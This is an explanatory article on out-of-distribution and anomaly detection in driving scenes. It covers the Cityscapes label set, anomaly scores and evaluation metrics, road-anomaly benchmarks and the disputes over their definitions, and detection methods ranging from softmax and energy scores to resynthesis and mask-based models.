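# Out-of-distribution detection in driving scenes: objects outside the label set and familiar objects out of context

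## How a driving system labels a scene, and what "out of distribution" means

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning system is running, that an input differs from the data its developers trained it on. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, use driving to explain why this matters: a car that meets a scene or object it never saw in training, and cannot decide safely, should raise an alert and hand control to a human. (A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so there the alarm has to trigger something else, such as slowing down or calling a remote operator.)

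"Differs from the training data" covers some very different situations, though. Consider four:

- A sofa lies on the road, and the car's software has no category for sofas.
- A billboard shows a picture of a stop sign, which looks like a stop sign but gives no instruction to traffic.
- A truck carries a load of traffic lights, which are real traffic lights but switched off and moving down the highway as cargo.
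- A charged fire hose, meaning one full of water under pressure, lies across a lane, low enough for a car to roll over although the driver must not.

These examples are all plausible. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) lists a "sofa dumped on the street" among plausible road objects. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) takes the billboard and the truck from the experience of Tesla drivers. Section 21708 of the California Vehicle Code forbids driving over a hose that a fire department is using, unless a suitable device protects it.

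### From pixels to labels

Perception software turns a camera's grid of coloured pixels into a description of the street. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common ways of doing this. Object detection draws a rectangular box around each object of interest and labels it with a category from a fixed list. Semantic segmentation assigns a category to every pixel in the image, including road and sky. This gives exact outlines but does not separate neighbouring objects of the same category, so two parked cars that overlap in the image become one region of "car".

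Both need a label set, the fixed list of classes that the model learns to assign. Driving research usually takes its label set from Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes this dataset, which the team recorded from a moving vehicle in 50 cities, most of them German. Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images in fine detail, taking more than an hour and a half per image, and another 20,000 coarsely. The team defined 30 classes, then dropped the rarest from the benchmark, which left 19. Six of these, as named in the code of the open-source computer-vision project OpenMMLab, are vehicles (bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train), and two are people (person and rider, meaning someone on a bicycle or motorcycle). The other eleven describe the setting and are road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation,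 sky, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light.

That list has no labels for furniture, animals or hoses. Annotators used another label, "void", when they could not tell what a region was, but training and scoring both skip void pixels, so a network trained in the standard way never learns to give "void" as an answer. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for unknown objects on roads, note that such networks therefore cannot classify an object as "none of the known categories".

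The reason lies in the last step of the computation. For each pixel the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and n is the number of classes. The outputs are positive and add up to one, and the pixel gets the label with the largest output. Suppose there are only three classes, and a pixel on the sofa gets logits of 2 for car, 1 for wall and 0 for road. Softmax gives car 67%, wall 24% and road 9%, so the pixel is labelled car. Now suppose the logits are −8, −9 and −10, as might happen if the pixel were unlike anything in the training data. The output is the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, and the overall level of evidence for the known classes is lost.

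An uncertain network can still spread its probability over many classes (an even spread over 19 gives each about 5%), and a low top probability is one of the oldest warning signs researchers have tried. But a low top probability isn't guaranteed for an unfamiliar object. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reports that models are often wrong with high confidence about things outside their training.

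Object detectors can also miss an unfamiliar object entirely. A segmentation network has to give the sofa's pixels some label, but a detector can leave the sofa without a box. *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (2024) addresses this failure of standard detectors to find objects outside their predefined categories.

### From labels to actions

In the conventional design, perception is the first stage of driving. Its output goes to a prediction stage, which forecasts where other road users will move over the next few seconds, and then to a planning stage, which chooses a path and a speed. Each stage works with what the previous one passes on. If the planner receives "stop sign, 30 metres ahead, right-hand side", it has no image that would show whether the sign is part of a billboard.

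Elhafsi and colleagues describe a simple planner that follows a route and obeys signals. When the detector identifies a stop sign, the car stops temporarily at the point on its route nearest to the sign. This is correct at a junction, but if the same sign appears on an advertisement beside a freeway, the car stops in a lane of fast traffic. It is hard to say which component failed, because the detector found what was arguably a stop sign and the planner stopped for it, as cars should. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore call this a system-level failure rather than a failure of any one component.

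The truck carrying traffic lights is a similar case, except that the labels are part of the problem. Common driving datasets, including BDD100K, do not distinguish working traffic lights from ones that drivers should disregard, although the difference matters for planning. A network trained on such data learns to label both "traffic light", so that label is correct for the truck's cargo under the dataset's labeling scheme.

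Some newer systems replace the separate stages with one network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands. This removes the hand-written rule about stop signs, but the network can still learn the same association from its training examples. Elhafsi and colleagues consider these odd combinations hard to guard against in both programmed and learned systems.

### The training distribution and how the world departs from it

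"Distribution" in the field's name has its statistical meaning. If X stands for images and Y for their labels, the training data are samples from a joint probability distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each kind of image and label occur together. Most models rely on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that inputs after deployment come from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs that come from this distribution are called in-distribution.

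The Cityscapes project's dataset overview lists daytime scenes from spring, summer and fall in good or medium weather. Cordts and colleagues deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because they believed these conditions need specialised techniques and datasets. A network trained only on Cityscapes is therefore outside its training distribution on a foggy evening, even if every object in view belongs to one of the 19 classes.

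In covariate shift, the appearance of the inputs changes but the classes stay the same. In semantic shift, new classes appear, such as a sofa on the road. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, covariate shift changes only the input distribution P(X), while semantic shift changes the label distribution P(Y) and therefore P(X) too, because new kinds of object produce new kinds of image. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, which seems right for roads, where a sofa in fog involves both. Its driving examples are a bicycle that the system has no concept of, and a system running at night, when the categories are familiar but performance is likely to drop.

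The distinction matters because the two cases call for different responses. Engineers want the network to keep labelling pedestrians correctly in fog and other bad weather. No correct label exists for the sofa, so the network should withhold its prediction and raise an alarm. Many authors therefore reserve the word "anomaly" for new kinds of object. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) do so explicitly in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, excluding changes of weather, season and time of day.

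The billboard and the truck fit this scheme badly. They involve no new class, so there is no semantic shift. Covariate shift is also a poor fit. It could cover them, since traffic lights lying on trucks are rarer in the training images than on the road that day, but it would group them with fog, even though the lights look normal and making the system more robust to weather won't help. Yang and colleagues mention contextual anomalies as a separate type, which they associate mainly with time-series data, and leave them out of their survey.

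A label-membership anomaly is an object, like the sofa, that fits no class in a given label set. A contextual anomaly is a scene whose objects are each familiar but stand in an unusual or inappropriate relation, like the sign and its billboard. A hazard, like the hose, is anything that calls for a change in the vehicle's behaviour to avoid harm, whether or not it is unusual. The hose also fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, but adding a "hose" class would not by itself make the car avoid it. Yang and colleagues use "semantic anomaly" for new classes, while Elhafsi and colleagues use the same phrase for odd combinations of known ones.

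### Anomaly scores

Detectors for any kind of anomaly usually produce an anomaly score, a number that is higher the more anomalous the input seems. In segmentation, each pixel gets its own score. The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax probability, so a pixel labelled "car" with 67% confidence scores 0.33. An engineer sets a threshold, and the system raises an alarm wherever the score exceeds it.

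Scores can also come from embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, that a neural network computes from an image, a region or a sentence so that similar contents get nearby vectors. A scene is suspect if its embedding is far from those of all the stored ordinary scenes, and the distance can serve as the score. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) applies this method to the billboard and the truck, using embeddings of written scene descriptions and embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space.

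A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. An engineer can give it an image of the road ahead and ask in plain language whether anything there could mislead the car, as *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) does with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reply is often just "normal" or "anomaly", which leaves the engineer no score and so no threshold to adjust.

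### Measuring a detector

Take 100,000 pixels, of which 1,000 belong to anomalous objects, and suppose that at some threshold a detector gives the following (invented) result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous pixels | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Normal pixels | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of normal pixels it wrongly flags, here 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, here 950 out of 2,930, or about 32%. A detector with a low false positive rate can therefore still be wrong about two thirds of the pixels it flags. Cityscapes images have about two million pixels each, so a 2% false positive rate means about 40,000 wrongly flagged pixels per image.

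Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies and adds false alarms. Since any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, researchers prefer summaries that cover all of them:

- AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
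- Average precision, or AUPRC, is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Guessing gives a value equal to the share of anomalies in the data, which is 0.01 in the example.
- FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. The table happens to sit at that point, so FPR95 here is 2%. Lower is better.

Shoeb and colleagues prefer AUPRC to AUROC for road scenes because anomalous pixels are so rare, and the table shows why. If there were ten times as many normal pixels, with the same recall and false positive rate, the detector would flag 19,800 normal pixels alongside the same 950 anomalous ones. Precision would fall from 32% to under 5%, but AUROC wouldn't change because it depends only on those two rates. Real data are more lopsided than the example in the table. In the road-obstacle images of Chan, Lis and colleagues, obstacles make up roughly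 one in 330 of the scored pixels.

Comparisons across papers need care because the papers don't all use the same positive class. Yang and colleagues treat normal samples as positive when they explain these measures, while the road benchmarks treat anomalies as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes AUPRC and what FPR95 measures. With normal samples as positive, FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of normal inputs.

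Counting pixels also favours large objects. A detector that outlines a nearby sofa but misses five distant boxes can score well, because the boxes cover few pixels. The road benchmarks therefore add a component-level measure, where a component is a connected patch of anomalous pixels. A true patch counts as found if the detector's output overlaps it by more than a set fraction, and a predicted patch counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on a true one. The F1 score combines these counts as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of patches found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of patches missed. Chan, Lis and colleagues average this score over overlap requirements from 25% to 75%.

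For a system that classifies whole scenes, the metrics are calculated the same way, but over images instead of pixels. A model that outputs only "normal" or "anomaly" has one recall and one false positive rate, which give a single point on an ROC plot, while a detector that outputs scores gives a curve. The detector's AUROC therefore can't be fairly compared with the model's single pair of rates.

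## Anomalies defined by the label set: the definition, its benchmarks and its disputed cases

In SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues define anomalies as objects that fit none of the class definitions in the training data, a definition they took from two earlier benchmarks, Fishyscapes and CAOS. A piano on the road is an anomaly because every label the network could give it would be wrong, whereas a car in a colour absent from the training data is not, because "car" is still the right label.

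The definition looks easy to apply because an annotator needs only the photograph and the list of classes, and doesn't have to know how the network behaves or whether the object endangers anyone.

### RoadAnomaly21

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two parts. RoadObstacle21 covers anything that lies on the road, whether or not its class is known, and so belongs with hazards. RoadAnomaly21 uses the definition above. It has 100 photographs from the web, each showing a different scene with at least one of 26 kinds of anomaly. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), gives elephants, cows, tractors, boat trailers, tents, pianos and traffic cones as examples. The anomalies can be anywhere in the picture, even in the sky, so many of them do not obstruct the road.

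Annotators gave every pixel one of three labels, with the 19 Cityscapes classes as the reference:

- "Not anomaly" covers everything that fits a Cityscapes class.
- "Anomaly" covers regions that the annotators could not clearly assign to any of those classes.
- "Void" covers things that fit no class but are of little interest on a street, such as mountains, water in the background and street lights. It also covers ambiguous cases, for instance where a scene looks very unlike Cityscapes. As in Cityscapes, scoring skips these pixels.

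Deciding what to label as void takes the most judgement. A mountain is an anomaly under the written definition, since Cityscapes has no class for it, but Chan and colleagues leave it out because no one needs a car to raise an alarm about a mountain. Leaving it out is sensible, but it requires a decision about relevance, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary. At least three people reviewed each labelled image. The labels for the 100 images are private, so teams have to submit their predictions to a server and can't tune a detector to the answers. Ten further images have public labels so that teams can check their output format.

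Anomalies make up about 14% of the scored pixels in RoadAnomaly21 but only about 0.3% in the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. Random guessing would therefore give an average precision of about 14% on the first benchmark and 0.3% on the second, so scores from the two aren't directly comparable.

### Where the anomalies come from

Anomalies are rare on ordinary drives, so dataset builders have to stage them, paste them in, search for them or create them by changing the labels. The counts below come from Chan et al. and Bogdoll et al.

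| Dataset | How the anomalies were obtained | Kinds of anomaly | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | Objects staged on streets and car parks near Stuttgart | 42 in all, 9 in the test part | 1,203 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found (2019) | A relabelled selection from Lost and Found | 7 | 275 |
| Fishyscapes Static (2019) | Objects cut out of the Pascal VOC photo collection and pasted into Cityscapes images | 12 | 1,000 |
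| CAOS BDD-Anomaly (2019) | Three ordinary classes withheld from training | 3 | 810 |
| RoadAnomaly21 (2021) | Photographs found on the web | 26 | 100 |

The larger datasets don't contain more kinds of anomaly. Many of the Lost and Found images are neighbouring frames of the same video, so the same few boxes and toys appear repeatedly. BDD-Anomaly has eight times as many images as RoadAnomaly21 but only three kinds of object: motorcycles, bicycles and trains. CAOS also has a simulated part, StreetHazards, with 250 different inserted objects, but most of them are placed where they are irrelevant to driving.

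Pasting objects into street scenes is easy and gives the builder full control over what appears, but Chan and colleagues object that the results are unrealistic and don't represent situations that arise in the world. Web photographs avoid this problem, but they come from many cameras and countries, while the networks under test have usually been trained on Cityscapes. A detector may therefore react to the unfamiliar look of a street, which the definition doesn't count as an anomaly, as well as to an object outside the label set, such as an elephant.

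### Disputed cases

Some objects are borderline members of a class. Chan and colleagues give the example of cars, vans and rickshaws. Under their labelling rules, a region that does not clearly fit any class is an anomaly, but an ambiguous region is void, so a rickshaw could be either. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, labelled Indian street scenes for a dataset called ISSU. They excluded auto-rickshaws as void because they are so common there, although the Cityscapes label list has no class for rickshaws, however common they are.

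Some objects appear in the training images but belong to no labelled class. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark discussed below, lists bridges, advertisement posts and the backs of street signs as common void regions in Cityscapes. They fit none of the 19 classes, so they are anomalies under the label-set definition. But SegmentMeIfYouCan also contains a stricter wording, under which an anomaly is an object that "strictly cannot be seen in the Cityscapes data". That wording excludes these objects because they do appear in Cityscapes images.

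The difference matters in practice because current detectors are very sensitive to objects that were present in training but ignored. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) found this in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* while checking the labels of their own dataset, so they left parking meters, utility boxes and lamps out of the scoring. They also criticise CODA, a collection of rare objects drawn from existing driving datasets, because its traffic cones and barriers may appear in the training images too. They accept this in a test of whether a model can separate named classes from unnamed ones, but not in a test of whether it notices something new.

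Lost and Found counts children and bicycles as anomalies, though Cityscapes has classes for people and bicycles, and adults in the same images are not anomalies. If anomalies are objects outside the label set, this is a mistake. A network that correctly labelled a child "person" would lose marks for missing an anomaly. Fishyscapes removed these sequences, and so did Chan and colleagues, whose cleaned test set has 1,043 images instead of 1,203. The original choice is easier to understand given the dataset's purpose. Bogdoll and colleagues describe it as the first to concentrate on small road hazards, and a child in the road is a hazard. The dataset was then used for anomaly detection with labels designed for hazards.

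Conversely, Huang and colleagues point out that a fallen tree belongs to a known class, vegetation, and is unusual only because it lies across the road. Under the label-membership definition it is not an anomaly, so a detector that does not flag it has made no error.

Some anomalies are ordinary objects whose class researchers have removed from the training data. For BDD-Anomaly, the CAOS team started from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and moved every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train out of the training and validation sets and into a new test set. This guarantees that the network's driving data contains no labelled example of the test objects, which is hard to guarantee for photographs from the web. Vistas-NP, a dataset from 2020, withholds every class associated with humans, so the anomalies in its 11,167 images are people. Its makers chose these classes because they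 worried that withheld trains look too much like the buses that remain in training.

Bogdoll and colleagues call such anomalies hypothetical, which seems right, because no company would put a car on the road if its network had no class for pedestrians. These datasets can show how a network behaves when a class is missing. In *SDAC*, a simulated dataset, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that a segmentation network trained without the label "bus" labelled an overturned white bus straight ahead as a building, though the bus's orientation may also have contributed to the error. They also note that datasets in this field share no consistent definition of an anomaly, and the cases above support this.

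### Adding a class removes the anomaly

All of this follows from one property of the definition. Write Y for a label set and A(Y) for the objects that fit no class in Y. If someone adds a class to Y and calls the longer list Y′, then every object in A(Y′) was already in A(Y), and whatever the new class covers has dropped out:

A(Y′) ⊆ A(Y) whenever Y ⊆ Y′

Whether an object is an anomaly therefore depends on the label set. The same motorcycle can be an anomaly for a network trained on BDD-Anomaly and an ordinary vehicle for one trained on Cityscapes.

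Changing the label set can turn a known object into an anomaly. ISSU draws some of its images from the India Driving Dataset, which labels traffic cones and short roadside poles as traffic signs, a known class. Laskar and colleagues removed them from that class and treated them as anomalies, in line with earlier anomaly benchmarks. The relabelling did not change the roads, the traffic or the danger of driving into the roadworks behind the cones.

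The definition's dependence on the label set isn't a flaw if the definition is read narrowly, because engineers who run a particular network need to know where its labels can't be trusted. Adding a class to a conventional network also takes more than a new label, since the network needs examples of the class before it can recognise it. But the number of anomalies is a poor measure of how dangerous or strange a road is. A developer who adds "cone", "bin" and "sofa" to the list, with training images for each, will see fewer anomalies, but as with the fire hose, the labels alone won't make the car drive any better.

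### What the newer benchmarks add

Most benchmarks published since 2024 keep the 19 classes, but several add conditions, so whether an object counts as an anomaly depends partly on where it is or the danger it poses.

ISSU limits anomalies to objects on the road or within two metres of it, a distance annotators judged by eye. Laskar and colleagues explain that unknown objects further away are less likely to affect the car. These distant objects are labelled void, as are frequent objects such as rickshaws and banners. The anomalies include tires, water tanks, fruit from roadside stalls, ropes, piles of mud, maintenance trenches and deep potholes. A pothole is hardly an object in the usual sense, and a Cityscapes annotator might well have labelled it "road".

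ISSU also tests whether a detector can tell the known classes apart. Earlier benchmarks mostly merge all known classes into one, so they don't penalise a system that flags the water tank but mistakes a pedestrian for a pole. ISSU keeps the 19 labels in its test images and adds the anomaly label as a twentieth. One of its four evaluation schemes penalises mistakes among the known classes together with wrong anomaly flags. ISSU also has its own training images from Indian roads, so the effect of new objects can be separated from the effect of new surroundings. On the same test objects, one detector, RbA, had an average precision of 79% after training on those images and 56% after training on Cityscapes. Much of the apparent failure to recognise anomalies may therefore be due to unfamiliar surroundings.

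OoDIS leaves membership alone and changes the unit of counting. Nekrasov and colleagues took the images of RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found, 787 test images in all, and outlined each anomalous object separately, so that a herd of cows is several anomalies where it used to be one patch. They score objects as small as ten pixels, since an anomaly in the distance is the one that the car still has time to react to. This asks a good deal of a detector. For a known class, the training examples show where one car ends and the next begins, but no examples show whether a stack of unfamiliar boxes is one thing or several. (The annotators decided on several.)

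The OoDIS rules expose another weakness in the label-set definition. They allow developers to train with stand-in anomalies from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and many detectors are trained this way. COCO has labelled cows, horses and elephants, and RoadAnomaly21 contains all three. A network may therefore have trained on many cows marked as "unknown" before it is tested on one. The cow still counts as an anomaly because it is outside the 19 classes, even though it is no longer new to the network.

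STU moves the problem to lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a 3D point cloud. It defines an anomaly as an object that is both absent from the training data and a possible danger to the vehicle and its passengers, especially one on the driving surface. Nekrasov and colleagues chose objects to avoid overlap with the labels of two standard driving datasets, then placed them on quiet roads while two spotters watched for traffic. Of the 70 recorded sequences with anomalies, 68 are staged and two show objects the team came across on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway. The team explicitly excludes collisions and unexpected behaviour by other drivers.

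The most recent lidar benchmark, *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), ties the definition more firmly to location. It contains 52 scenes recorded in clear weather, cloud, rain, snow and darkness. An outlier is any object outside 19 known classes that is on or immediately next to a drivable surface, a term that here includes the kerb. Permanent fixtures away from the road, such as bus shelters, benches and bins on the far side of the pavement, go into a category that the scoring ignores. A small bin at the kerb can therefore be an anomaly, while an identical bin a few metres further off is background. Yan and colleagues present the rule as a way to draw an objective boundary, and it does spare annotators a lot of argument. But the label then depends on where an object is as well as what it is, which is close to how one would describe a contextual anomaly.

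### Models that take their labels as text

The definition assumes that a model has a fixed list of classes. Open-vocabulary segmentation loosens this assumption. The network computes an embedding for each small region of the image and each class name, then gives each region the name with the most similar embedding. A user can add "sofa" by typing the word, without retraining the network, so the list can change from one image to the next.

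There is still a list, though. Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, stress that somebody has to write it, that it can't cover everything a car might meet, and that long lists can make the model worse at the ordinary classes. Their method, Clipomaly, starts from the Cityscapes names and works in stages:

1. It measures how evenly each region's similarity is spread over the known names. A region that resembles all of them about equally is probably none of them.
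2. It groups such regions into a mask of unknown areas.
3. It looks for a word that matches the mask, either in a large dictionary or among the suggestions of a separate image-tagging model.
4. It adds the word to the list and segments the image again.

An object is now an anomaly only until the method names it. A sofa, for example, is unknown in the second stage and identified as a sofa in the fourth, although the method still reports it as unknown for the benchmarks. Reichard and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less here because a wrongly flagged region still gets a meaningful name. That is true only if a later part of the system uses the name.

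Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, detect anomalies by the class name their model gives each pixel, without searching for unknown regions. They supply the model with the 19 Cityscapes names and 150 more from COCO-Stuff, a general image dataset, after removing those that overlap with Cityscapes. Any pixel that receives one of the 150 counts as out of distribution. This rule beat four specialised detectors on five road benchmarks. Under this rule, an anomaly can be an object the model recognises. The model can name a sofa, which is an anomaly only because the Cityscapes list, from 2016, omits it. The rule also works when the model calls a tent an umbrella, since neither is on the Cityscapes list. However, an object that resembles none of the 169 names still gets one of them, and the method misses it if that name is a Cityscapes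 class such as "wall".

Researchers disagree about whether it is worth identifying what an unknown object is. Zhao and colleagues argue that the label "unknown" is not enough for safe decisions, because an animal, a tool and a piece of debris call for different responses. *LOC* (2025), a paper on predicting which parts of the space around a car are occupied, argues that in driving it is more critical to detect unknown classes than to classify them in detail. Both can be right, depending on how much time the car has to react. Just before a collision it needs to detect the object, but with a few seconds to spare it would benefit from identifying the object as a deer, which may jump.

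*OODBench* (2026) argues that the boundary between in and out of distribution is ill-defined for general vision-language models, which learn from vast collections of images and text, and that category-based definitions are inadequate for them. It is also hard to check whether an object was absent from training, because outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. One alternative the paper proposes is to look for objects that have little to do with the main content of a scene, a criterion closer to context than to class.

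Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, replace the list with a test of the individual model. Take an image x, a concept a that belongs to it, and the model's similarity score s(x, a) between the two. The concept is recognised if

s(x, a) > τ

where τ is a threshold set separately for each model. Otherwise the pair is out of distribution for that model. To find τ, they ran each model on 2,000 unrelated images, noted the highest similarity of each image to any of 553 concept phrases, and chose a value that only about 5% of the images exceeded. They then tested 37 models on 30,752 images, none of them chosen with driving in mind. The share of concepts recognised ran from 1.3% to 79.8%, and newer models were not reliably better: the average for those released in 2025 was 72.5%, against 74.6% for 2024.

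These figures depend on the threshold, and some of the failures may be due to the images, since about half came from web searches, which can return pictures of the wrong thing. The proposed definition does avoid calling a sofa unknown when the model can recognize one. But what counts as unknown is still relative, now to a model and a threshold instead of a list. The definition also requires someone to supply the right concept to test the model on, which is possible in a benchmark but not on the road, where nobody identifies the object ahead for the car.

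An end-to-end driving network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. It has no output classes, so the label-membership definition cannot be applied to it. A developer could borrow the Cityscapes list and call everything else anomalous, but that would make cones and bins anomalous even if the network had learned from many examples to steer around them. The other condition in STU, absence from the training data, still makes sense, and a developer who has the footage can search it for sofas. But the footage may show a sofa only on a pavement on collection day, where the right response was to drive past, so finding one would not show that the network can handle a sofa in the road.

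## How detectors find objects outside the label set

Most detectors on these benchmarks start from a segmentation network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes and turn something it computes into an anomaly score for each pixel. The survey *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) divides these methods into four groups: those that use the network unchanged, those that retrain it with outside examples, those that rebuild the image, and those that draw on larger pretrained models. The groups overlap, and most new methods keep parts of older ones.

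### Scores from the logits

Take one pixel of the sofa and a network with only three classes: road, car and traffic sign. Suppose the logits are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 2.72, which add up to 14.59, so softmax gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The network labels the pixel "road". Three common scores use these numbers:

- Maximum softmax probability: 1 − max pᵢ = 1 − 0.51 = 0.49.
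- Entropy: −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 1.02 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The maximum for three classes is ln 3 = 1.10, when all three are equally likely.
- Energy: −T ln Σ exp(zᵢ/T), where T is a temperature setting. With T = 1 this is −ln 14.59 = −2.68. Higher energy means a more anomalous pixel.

The table compares the sofa pixel with an ordinary road pixel, and with a second sofa pixel whose logits are all lower by 10.

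| Pixel | Logits | Highest probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 10, 1, 1 | over 0.99 | 0.002 | −10.0 |
| Sofa | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.02 | −2.68 |
| Sofa, weaker evidence | −8.0, −8.5, −9.0 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 7.32 |

All three scores separate the sofa from the road. Only the energy score separates the two sofa pixels, because it depends on the overall level of the logits.

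The largest logit, taken before softmax, keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes. It also avoids a problem that arises when similar classes, such as car, bus and truck, split the probability between them: an ordinary van may get no high probability for any class and so look like an unknown object. But logits tend to be higher for some classes than for others, so a later version, standardised max logits, subtracts each class's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In a test by Shoeb and colleagues on one network, the largest logit reached an average precision of 60% on the cleaned Lost and Found images, against 37% for entropy. On RoadObstacle21, both reached 43%.

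Entropy also rises where there is no unknown object, such as at a pixel on the line between road and sidewalk, where both labels are plausible. None of these scores detects the sofa if the network assigns it a logit of 10 for "car".

Other methods look at the features inside the network instead of its output. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far a pixel's features are from the average for each class, allowing for how widely that class varies. In a 2022 comparison, Chan and colleagues found that such methods may be detecting unfamiliar surroundings more than unfamiliar objects. One method, which estimates how common a pixel's features were in training, had an average precision of 62% on Lost and Found, whose streets resemble those in Cityscapes, but only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, which has many kinds of road surface.

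### Training with outside examples

If a network isn't reliably uncertain about unknown objects, developers can train it to be. Entropy maximisation does this with two sets of images. On Cityscapes images the network learns the usual labels. On images from COCO, which stand in for everything unknown, it learns to spread its probability evenly. The combined loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

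L = (1 − λ) · L_known + λ · L_outside, with L_outside = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

where n is the number of classes and λ sets the balance between the two. With three classes, L_outside is smallest, at 1.10, when every probability is one third. A confident answer of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 costs 3.08, so training pushes the network away from such answers on the outside images. Afterwards, the entropy of each pixel serves as its score.

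When Shoeb and colleagues added this training to the same network, average precision for entropy rose from 43% to 82% on RoadObstacle21 and from 37% to 85% on Lost and Found. Accuracy on the ordinary classes, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell by about two points. The researchers consider such a loss highly undesirable in many practical settings, since known objects are far more common than unknown ones.

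The choice of outside examples matters too. In Chan and colleagues' comparison on Lost and Found, a network with an extra output trained on the void regions of Cityscapes, which show real things on real streets, reached only 5%, while entropy maximisation with COCO reached 78%. The two methods also differ in their training objective, so the images may not explain the whole gap. Few studies examine which outside images work best, and a network may learn to recognise particular objects, such as COCO's cows, instead of unfamiliarity in general.

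Residual Pattern Learning, a method from 2023, avoids the loss of accuracy by freezing the original network and training a separate module for anomalies. The car then has two maps, and Zhao and colleagues point out in their survey that these can disagree. The anomaly map may show an object where the ordinary map shows none, and the planner has to choose which map to use.

### Rebuilding the image from its labels

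Resynthesis looks for the consequences of a wrong label instead of signs of doubt. It can therefore work when the network is confidently wrong, and in its original form it needs no pictures of anomalies. It has three steps:

1. The segmentation network labels every pixel. Suppose it labels the sofa "road".
2. A generative network, trained to turn label maps into street photographs, paints a new image from the labels alone. It paints asphalt where the sofa was.
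3. A comparison network receives the original image, the rebuilt image and the labels, and scores each pixel by how much the two images disagree.

Developers train the comparison network by changing some labels in ordinary scenes, which produces many examples of how a mislabelled object alters the rebuilt image.

The comparison step is a weak point because a label map contains no colours. A red car may come back blue, and subtracting one image from the other would then raise a false alarm. Later versions compare higher-level features, and SynBoost, one of these, also uses the entropy map. In Chan and colleagues' 2022 comparison, average precision on RoadObstacle21 was 38% for the original method and 71% for SynBoost. The method is also slow because it has to label, repaint and compare every frame. Zhao and colleagues note that interest in this family of methods has declined.

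### Scoring regions instead of pixels

Scores computed pixel by pixel tend to be patchy, with half a sofa flagged and a rim of false alarms around each parked car. Mask2Former, a segmentation network from 2022, offers a way around this because it classifies regions. It has a fixed number of queries, typically 100, which are learned vectors that each produce two outputs. One is a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The other is a set of class probabilities for the region under the mask, including one for "no object". A pixel's total for class k is

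qₖ = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) · mᵢ

where mᵢ is the value of mask i at that pixel and pᵢ(k) is the probability that the mask shows class k.

Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, used 1 − max qₖ as the anomaly score, which moves the maximum-softmax idea from pixels to masks. On its own this failed. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found (the ones with public labels), average precision was 11% and FPR95 was 89%. Their method, Mask2Anomaly, makes three changes:

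- Mask2Former refines each query using only the pixels inside its current mask, so it can miss anomalies in the background. Mask2Anomaly also uses the pixels outside the mask.
- The team pasted objects cut from 300 COCO images into Cityscapes scenes and trained the network to keep a wide margin between the scores of pasted and ordinary pixels.
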